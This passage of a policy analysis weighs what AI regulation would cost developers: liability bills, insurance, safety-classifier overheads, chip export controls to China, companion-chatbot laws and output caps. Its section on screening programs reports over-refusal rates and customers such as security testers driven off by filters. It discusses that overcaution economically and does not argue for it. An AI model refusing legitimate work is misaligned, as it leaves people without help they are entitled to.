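- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March would give developers and the companies that use their models a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability.

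The strictest version is a model bill for states, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill would also allow class actions and void any contract that forces others to cover a developer's losses, according to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026). Of these provisions, the last would cost developers the most in ordinary business, because it would undo the contracts that now protect them.

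During the debate over SB 1047, law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that developers should be strictly liable for the harms their models cause. Strict liability would spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. But developers would also pay for harm they could not have prevented, and might withdraw useful services to avoid that liability.

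### Who wants liability, and how much

Liability has supporters among people who oppose most other AI rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. The senators behind the hacking bill also argued that liability would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but they wanted to change the law. The difference is large for a developer, because existing law leaves the victim to argue about who was responsible, and nobody may have to pay.

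Anthropic took a position between these in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. It asked legislators to narrow the state's power to punish companies before any harm had happened. Companies could instead be held liable if a catastrophe occurred, and the quality of their safety plans would count in deciding liability. Such a rule costs a careful developer little until something goes wrong.

In April 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published its safety and transparency reports,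 so a merely careless developer that published its reports would be protected. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would also let a company meet the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law, capped what victims could claim, but it guaranteed them a fund and later made it easier to collect. SB 3444, the Illinois bill, also limits liability, but its conditions concern only the developer's conduct and paperwork and compensate no one. The shield covers the disasters that companies have the weakest commercial reasons to prevent. There is a case for it, since the promise of protection could persuade a developer to publish more than it would under a disclosure law alone, and no developer can control every customer.

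Two months later, the Institute for Security and Technology took the opposite view in its review of OpenAI's framework for federal regulation. It argued that the other duties needed to be backed by liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour (a general exemption from lawsuits). Senator Cynthia Lummis had earlier proposed a trade in her RISE Act, which VentureBeat summed up as "transparency as the price of limited liability".

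Technology trade groups opposed a proposed EU directive specific to AI that would have made it easier to sue over harm, and the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. But the EU did pass an update to its liability law for all products. The updated law makes producers strictly liable when defective software, including AI, injures people or damages their property, and it applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

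### When insurance would make developers more careful

Insurance lets a company carry a liability that it could not risk alone, but it can also make the company less careful because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. Insurers can set premiums by each client's risk, inspect its practices, refuse to cover careless ones, leave part of every loss with the client, and pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm if these efforts prevent more losses than moral hazard causes.

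Trout argues that insurers are most likely to make companies more careful when something else is making them careless. Customers punish a company whose product fails them, so an insurer adds little there. They have less reason to punish it for harming strangers, and frontier developers also race each other for market share and tend to be run by optimists. Insurers therefore have the most carelessness to correct where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders.

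The same insurers may fail to correct them, because they sometimes set premiums too low to win clients, and sometimes teach clients to comply only on paper or hide information that a court could use. Trout proposes a legal duty to carry insurance, limited to catastrophic risks and preferably provided by one specialised insurer that the developers own together. A single insurer has no rival to underbid it, and it keeps the full benefit of any safety research it funds. He would forbid each developer from setting up its own private insurer, since the company would only be insuring itself with its own money. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

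The nuclear industry offers some support. Its common fund gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of every other plant. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants, and the industry's jointly owned insurer uses the grades to set premiums. Fear of stricter regulation and of another accident also motivated the operators, so the fund is only part of the explanation.

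An AI fund would have far fewer members than the American nuclear fund, which about 95 reactors support. To match its $16 billion, five to ten frontier developers would have to promise $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion each. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller developer might not. Developers seem unlikely to arrange cover on this scale unless the law requires it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is under a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California law.

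### What screening programs cost

The cost of run-time safeguards is easier to estimate than the cost of liability. Suppose a company's chips can process K units of work a day and each sale takes one unit. If screening adds a fraction a to the work for each sale, the company can make at most K/(1 + a) sales a day. If it was already selling at full capacity, a 5% overhead cuts its sales by about 4.8%.

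With spare capacity, the same overhead would add only 0.75 cents per dollar of revenue, which is 5% of the roughly 15 cents Anthropic spends on serving customers. Screening therefore costs about six times as much in a shortage.

The best published figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which one classifier read each request and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it. The system added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, including both correct and mistaken refusals. An earlier prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

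A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper design. A small program checks internal signals that the main model already produces, which takes very little extra computing, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. If the larger classifier added 50% to the cost of each conversation it checked, and checked one in 100, the average cost would rise by only 0.5%. Anthropic reported an overhead of about 1% for the new system, and the refusal rate on real traffic fell to 0.05%.

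OpenAI reported a higher figure in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), saying that checking content for safety had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. That is an overhead of as much as 19% on the remaining work.

The table applies these overheads to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, assuming that every request needs screening and prices stay fixed.

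| Overhead | Sales lost at full capacity | Revenue lost per quarter at full capacity | Added cost per quarter with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anthropic, 2026) | 1.0% | $170 million | $26 million |
| 5% (worked example) | 4.8% | $810 million | $130 million |
| 19% (OpenAI's highest, 2025) | 16% | $2.7 billion | $490 million |
| 23.7% (Anthropic, 2025) | 19% | $3.3 billion | $600 million |

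Refusals also lose sales. If refused requests are worth as much as others, a refusal rate of 0.38% loses $65 million a quarter, and a rate of 0.05% loses under $9 million. But some customers, such as biologists and security testers, may run into the filter every day and move to a rival. If security work brought in 5% of revenue and a filter drove away a fifth of those customers, the company would lose 1% of its revenue, 20 times the loss estimated from an average refusal rate of 0.05%. Filters against hacking should lose more sales this way than filters against biological weapons, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

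### Compliance bill or cap

Anthropic began using its classifiers on its most capable models in May 2025, before any American law required them, and OpenAI also chose to pay for its checks. Companies evidently accept a per-use cost that they can measure, adjust and reduce through engineering. They would be less willing to accept a law that prescribed the method. A statute that copied Anthropic's 2025 design could have taken almost a fifth of sales from a company selling all its capacity, for protection that, a year later, cost about 1%. A law that set a required level of protection and left the method open would let the cost fall.

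Liability works the same way up to a point. Developers can accept frequent, modest, insurable claims and can raise prices to cover them, especially if their rivals face the same claims. But when the largest possible loss exceeds what they own or can insure, they will fight liability as if it were a cap on revenue, since the only sure way to reduce that loss is to sell less. The reactor makers did this in 1957, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield is consistent with it.

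A legislator who wants strict liability to pass could therefore offer a high limit on each company's total payment in return for compulsory insurance and a common fund. The limit would have to be far above $1 billion to matter for safety, because a developer of Anthropic's size earned that much every five or six days in the third quarter.

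## Bans on particular customers or uses

A company that fears lawsuits over one group of customers can stop serving that group. Governments sometimes impose a similar restriction on a whole industry by forbidding sales to a country, to an age group or for a particular purpose. Unlike a cap on total output, such a ban hurts some companies badly and doesn't affect others, so the industry rarely fights it together.

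### Who loses and who gains

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 chips a month and sells them for $30,000 each. Buyers at home want 90 and buyers abroad want 30, so it divides the supply in proportion, selling 75 at home and 25 abroad. If the government then bans exports, the home buyers take the 90 chips they wanted and 10 go unsold. The chipmaker loses 10% of its revenue, although foreigners had bought 25% of its output. The home buyers gain 15 chips, and their foreign competitors lose all 25 of theirs.

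The chipmaker is therefore likely to oppose the ban, and its home customers are likely to quietly favor it. The chipmaker would probably object even in a shortage, when home buyers would buy all 100 chips, because foreign orders help keep its prices up and the shortage may end before the ban does.

A ban can also create business for companies that help enforce it. GeoComply, which checks users' locations for betting and video services, signed a letter in favour of tracking AI chips abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The chip industry's trade association strongly opposed the bill.

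### Chip exports to China, 2022 to 2026

The longest-running example is the US restriction on chip sales to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | What the government did | What happened to Nvidia's sales |
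|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence to sell China the best AI chips and the machines for making them | Nvidia had warned of up to $400 million in lost sales in one quarter; it designed slower versions for China |
| October 2023 | Extended the rule to the slower versions | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion |
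| Summer 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Few sales, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Allowed the stronger H200 for approved customers, in return for 25% | No approved chips had shipped by May 2026 |
| November 2026 | Tightened the rules for data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries | Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries |

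A ban costs a seller most when the product suits only the banned customers. The H20 caused the largest loss because Nvidia had designed it to fit under the American limits, and few customers outside China wanted it. Besides the write-off, Nvidia lost $2.5 billion of sales in the quarter when the licence rule began and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. Its total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion over those two quarters, because buyers elsewhere were waiting for its better chips.

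The December 2025 permission followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. President Trump called the government's share of the proceeds a tariff, and the Commerce Department wrote the change into a rule in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, based on licensing records that a House committee released. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

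### How the companies lined up

Nvidia's clearest lobbying victory came in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025) warned Congress that the requirements would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce" and reduce the sales that pay for research. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, which attracts other measures because it passes every year. The act's Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

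Some of Nvidia's biggest customers wanted the GAIN AI Act to pass. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Both companies were short of chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Nvidia's Chinese customers in the queue. Earlier that year, Microsoft had attacked an export control that would have cut off its own customers, a Biden administration rule limiting how much AI computing power most countries could buy from American companies.

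The interim rule of November 2026 similarly exempts American companies from the new licences for the five countries, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). American cloud companies can therefore keep building there while local competitors wait for licences, so the American companies have less reason than Nvidia to fight the rule.

In 2026, Congress considered three more bills on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress a say over others. The Chip Security Act would require ways to track the location of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative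 think tank that supports them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the White House in September to remove or soften the provisions.

Anthropic supports all three bills. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that it left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, after ITI urged Congress to drop the bills. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia remained members. OpenAI's membership doesn't establish its own position, because ITI (2025) said an earlier letter expressed its members' collective opinion and not that of any single company. In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, OpenAI sought to keep China from using American AI systems while making it easier to sell them to allied countries.

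Anthropic gives up little by supporting a ban that would take customers from Nvidia. It has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, which its chief executive says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. It is also short of chips and competes with Chinese developers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese companies were closing the gap by training their models on the answers of American ones. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. But Anthropic gave up its own majority Chinese-owned customers before any law required it, which is some evidence that it believes the security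 argument.

### Security against substitution

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies and their allies control the best chip designs and the machines for making the chips. The security argument for export controls is that if China can't buy the chips or the machines, its developers will train weaker models and serve fewer users, and its armed forces will have less computing power for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. The *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) from FDD Action, which campaigns for a tougher foreign policy, says the controls have already made Chinese AI laboratories less competitive. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the strongest of those laboratories, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

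The controls could also make other AI safety rules cheaper for American developers, because a rule that delays their releases costs them less if their Chinese competitors are further behind.

Opponents answer that the controls hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei. These companies would then have guaranteed buyers, revenue to spend on better chips, and programmers used to their software. Huang put this case in positive terms to the Senate, arguing in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In May 2025 he had called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%.

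The disagreement is largely about whether Chinese chipmakers are held back by a lack of customers or a lack of machines. A ban on Nvidia sales to China helps them if they lack customers, but if they lack machines, the extra orders will mostly lengthen their waiting lists, at least for several years. They do lack machines, because the Netherlands has never let ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell those machines to China. This is the argument for passing the MATCH Act together with the chip ban, since each makes the other more effective.

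China's actions in 2025 and 2026 weaken the opponents' argument, because it limited chip purchases even when Washington allowed them. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Lawfare describes China as having both approved and throttled imports of the H200. A government that wants its own chip industry will protect it whether or not America sells. However, American threats to cut off supply are one reason Beijing wants its own industry, and no one can know how Chinese policy would have developed without the controls.

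### The hearings of December 2026

A ban on particular customers works only if the seller can identify them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips, more than the government had licensed for China by May.

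The researchers' public evidence is trade data. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, partly because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its next stop. The figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that China imported through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many held AI chips. The researchers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data, and their estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also rests on private sources that outsiders can't check.

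Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and has faced allegations of diverting some to China.

Members of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for over 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said no company could stop smuggling alone. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the export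 licences, in case he doesn't appear on December 17.

The three bills made their biggest advance around the time of the hearing, but the hearing did not cause it. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott gave the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill shortly before the hearing began. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, says the Senate's draft had included them since July. Semafor reported that the White House still opposed them in August. The scandal more plausibly explains why resistance weakened in the autumn, because it made voting for Nvidia's position embarrassing.

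The version that Scott approved would bar companies from selling Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which smuggling rules don't cover because the chips never enter China. Lawmakers softened some terms by shortening the ban from two years and letting equipment makers such as ASML continue to service restricted machines in China with American permission. Congress had not passed the package by December 5. Opponents such as Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted the defence bill passed without provisions that might harm the chip industry.

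Before the hearing, Nvidia created a compliance chief position and a board committee on export controls. It also said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. Dille (2026) reported the changes in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, three days before Huang testified. Tracking adds a compliance cost that Nvidia would much rather pay than lose the customers.

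### Two California bills on companion chatbots

On October 13, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Both bills concerned companion chatbots, AI systems that hold personal conversations and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Parents had blamed such systems for teenagers' suicides.

| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
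|---|---|---|
| Main rule for minors | Tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content | Don't offer them a companion chatbot if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, or talk about sex with them |
| Other duties | Publish and follow a plan for responding to suicidal users; report to the state every year from July 2027 | Further limits on unsupervised therapy and on putting agreement with the child above the truth |
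| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation; injured children could also sue |
| Likely effect on sales | Minors remain customers | Companies either prove that the chatbot is safe or turn minors away |

AB 1064 was broad mainly because of the word "foreseeably." A developer can make a language model much less likely to give a harmful answer but can't prove that it never will, so almost any chatbot could fail its test. If a court counted each child as one violation, a service with 100,000 teenage users could face $2.5 billion in penalties. Many companies would have found it safer to exclude minors than to defend their product in court.

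Newsom wrote that he vetoed AB 1064 because its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of companion chatbots. He said he supported the bill's aim but argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. His message did not mention the companies' revenue.

Trade groups had made much the same argument. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1064, and the latter supported the final version of SB 243 because it protected children without a general ban. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, sponsored AB 1064 and withdrew its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, partly by dropping a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep users talking. Tech Oversight California, a group that favours stricter rules, estimated that technology companies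 and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million fighting such measures in the first half of 2025, AP reported. The estimate doesn't separate the two bills.

The two bills make a useful comparison because the same governor decided on both on the same day, about the same products and under pressure from the same industry. His choice fits the prediction that a rule is easier to pass if it lets companies keep their customers than if it makes companies turn them away. But the bills also differed in the size of their penalties and in how easily a company could tell whether it was complying. A governor unconcerned with the companies' revenue could have rejected AB 1064 because it was vague or because students would lose access. The decisions also weren't independent, since signing SB 243 made it easier to veto the stricter bill without seeming indifferent to children.

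### Age limits after the veto

The companies soon adopted some of the limits that their trade groups had opposed. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest companion chatbot companies, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations by November 25. It said minors made up less than 10% of its users, and it was facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or come to harm. A company in that position can earn less from its few young users than it might have to pay in lawsuits over them.

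Larger companies imposed narrower restrictions. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but still let them use its general assistant. The same month, OpenAI introduced software that estimates ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour and applies stricter settings to those who appear to be under 18, which keeps teenagers as customers. Anthropic already required users of its Claude chatbot to be adults, so a ban on minors would have cost it less than it would have cost any of these competitors.

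Two weeks after Newsom's veto, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. In California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, then agreed on a joint text in January 2026. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and protect those who seemed to be minors, without barring them from chatbots. Australia made age checks compulsory from March 2026 for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content.

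An age limit also affects adults, because a company has to judge every user's age to exclude minors. A strict check may require an identity document or a photograph of the user's face. Some adults will refuse and leave, so a ban on minors can also reduce sales to adults. Age estimation avoids most of that loss, but it lets some teenagers through and treats some adults as children. A company that earns little from minors might therefore still oppose a ban on them if the law required strict proof of age.

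## Caps on output

A ban on selling to one group of customers helps some companies in an industry and hurts others, while a limit on the industry's total output reduces sales for all of them. Two economists explained in 1975 why an industry might still want such a limit. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on their production.

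### How a cap can make an industry richer

Suppose customers would buy 80 units of a product at $20 each, and one unit fewer for each $1 increase in price, so that P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs $20 to make. Competing firms undercut each other until the price is $20, so they sell 80 units and make no profit beyond the normal return on their investment.

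The government now allows the industry to sell only 60 units. Customers bid for the smaller supply and the price rises to $40. The firms earn $20 on each of the 60 units, or $1,200. Economists call this extra profit a quota rent. Customers are $1,400 worse off, because they pay the firms $1,200 more for the 60 units and lose the $200 benefit they would have had from the 20 units they no longer buy.

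The firms could not easily arrange this on their own, because each would gain by secretly selling one more unit for $40 that costs $20 to make. Antitrust law also forbids agreements to limit output. A legal cap enforces the limit for them. Their combined profit is largest, at $1,600, when the cap is 40 units. A tighter cap reduces it, but even a cap of 10 units would leave the industry $700 better off than competition did.

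A tax of $20 a unit would lead to the same price and the same 60 units, but the government would collect the $1,200. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that this explains why governments so often limit quantities when most economists recommend taxes. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* summarises their argument as saying that regulated firms prefer the limit and have the political means to get it. Yohe adds that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely justified when regulators are uncertain about costs and benefits. If slightly more output would do far more harm, fixing the quantity is the safer choice. Main and Baird's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1976) identifies an error in the 1975 article's account of how two consumers would each react to equal quotas, but the error does not affect the argument about industries.

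The $1,200 depends on four conditions. The cap has to apply to every seller, because firms outside it would make the missing 20 units and push the price back to $20. The market has to stay closed to newcomers, who would do the same. Existing firms have to receive free permits to sell. If the government auctioned 60 permits instead, firms would bid up to $20 for each and the government would get the $1,200. Customers must also not have a good substitute.

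The gain also depends on how much competition there was before the cap. A monopolist facing the same customers would already sell 40 units at $60, so a cap above 40 would change nothing and a cap below 40 would cost it money.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Scientists warned in the 1970s that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and the United States then banned them in most spray cans. Other countries kept using them, and world production kept growing, according to Time. DuPont wrote in 1986 that it had long wanted regulators to wait for more research, because any damage would be gradual and there seemed to be time to study it.

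That year the company reversed its position and supported an international limit on CFC production. Researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont faced the threat of stricter rules at home. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that economic interest also played a large part. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets for substitutes. A rule that applied only in the United States would have limited DuPont but not its European competitors.

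Without a rule, DuPont would have struggled to sell the substitutes, because few customers would pay more for a new chemical while CFCs remained cheap. It also needed time for safety testing. In 1988 its leading candidate was 134a, a compound without chlorine, the element that destroys ozone. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont and its rival Allied-Signal expected to spend at least five years testing the safety of their alternatives. A DuPont manager warned that a small change to such a compound could make it far more toxic.

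The Montreal Protocol, which 24 nations agreed in 1987, suited that timetable. It froze industrial countries' production at about the 1986 level from 1989 and required them to halve it within roughly a decade. Developing countries had longer to comply, so the expected cut in world production by 1999 was 35%, according to Time. The United States gave its production rights free to existing producers in proportion to their 1986 output, which met the conditions for a quota rent. The Environmental Protection Agency warned that producers could make billions of dollars in windfall profits. Congress responded with a tax on CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound, which took part of that gain.

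In early March 1988 DuPont still maintained that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile report from Greenpeace, quotes this statement as proof that the company wanted to delay regulation until it could dominate the market for substitutes. The statement also fits a company that profits from a moderate cap but not from a ban. But later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. It probably would not have given up the quota rent so quickly if that had been its main reason for supporting the treaty. The substitutes and the scientific evidence explain more of its support.

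Two features of this case made agreement easier than it would be for AI. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had another product to sell to the same customers. The damage also grew with every ton, so cutting production reduced the harm directly.

### Boeing and Wells Fargo

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found serious lapses in how Boeing built its planes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then barred the company from making more than 38 MAX jets a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the restriction unprecedented. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026.

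For more than a year the cap cost Boeing little, because a strike and the effort to fix its factories kept output below 38 a month. Production problems also held output back after the latest increase. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September 2026 that a wing shortage was delaying the move to 47. Boeing wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, and *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the company must still complete an FAA audit before it speeds up production.

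The cap did not bring Boeing a quota rent. Airlines agree prices years before delivery, so Boeing could not charge more for scarce planes, and its competitor Airbus remained free to expand. But Boeing did not lose many customers, because Airbus also had a long waiting list, so most of Boeing's loss came from delayed deliveries. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, put the backlog of MAX orders at 4,870, which would take more than eight and a half years to build at 47 a month.

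Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank could not grow until it improved its governance and controls. The limit was the $1.95 trillion in assets, mostly loans and investments, that the bank held at the end of 2017.

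*Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit that year. Executives thought they could meet the Federal Reserve's conditions in about a year, but it took more than seven. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt) estimated the missed profits at roughly $36 billion, or about $5 billion a year. The total is nearly 200 times the $185 million the bank was fined in 2016 over unauthorized accounts. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown like its main competitors, which is doubtful for a bank with such a damaged reputation. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) found that other large banks' assets rose by between 18.5% and 141.8% while the cap was in force.

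The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risks and check its procedures. Executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored it out of 100, and executives with low scores had to redo some of the work. An outside reviewer also had to assess the changes. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after its own assessment, and ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026.

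The cap also hurt customers. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the first $349 billion of funding ran out. The order's wording also caused delay, because the bank and the Federal Reserve took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy.

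### Caps that divide a market and caps on one company

The CFC limits and the two company caps had opposite effects on the firms they covered, though all of them restricted quantity.

| | CFC limits | Boeing | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Every producer in the countries that joined | One company | One company |
| Who gained from the scarcity | Existing producers, until Congress taxed part of the gain | Airbus, a little | Other large banks |
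| What ended or loosened the cap | Nothing; governments tightened it into a ban | FAA approval, one step at a time | An outside review, then a decision by the Federal Reserve |
| The companies' position | DuPont supported limits from 1986 | Worked to satisfy the FAA and raise the limit | Executives flew to Washington to argue against it |

A cap that divides a market can win industry support because it protects existing sellers from competition. A cap on one company lets competitors take its customers, so they have little reason to help it fight the cap. The company itself will resist, but it also has a strong reason to fix its controls.

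The AI industry has no equivalent of the Wells Fargo order, but such an order would severely affect a fast-growing developer. If a regulator had frozen Anthropic's sales at their second-quarter level, its third-quarter revenue would have been $11.6 billion instead of $17 billion. The lost $5.4 billion is almost 60 times the most the company could be fined over a quarter under the FRONTIER Act for refusing an auditor access, at $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials limit a model's users, comes closest to allowing such a freeze. A growth freeze would be easier for an official to order than a shutdown, since existing customers could keep using the model.

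A freeze on a developer's customer numbers would improve safety mainly by giving the developer an incentive to meet the conditions for lifting it. Building fewer planes a month gives inspectors more time for each one, but a developer with a fixed number of customers can still serve a dangerous user or train a dangerous model. The freeze would therefore need a condition that the company can meet and an outsider can check, such as repairing the safeguard that failed. An unclear condition could lead to a long dispute over wording, as it did for Wells Fargo.

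### Moratoriums on data centres

The AI industry's computing power sits in data centres, so a halt to building them would cap how much it can sell in future years. Several American states have moved towards one. On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for new large data centres, along with measures to protect households, according to French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide pause on the largest centres. Legislators found her order too weak, and as of December 2 their bill had still not reached her, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

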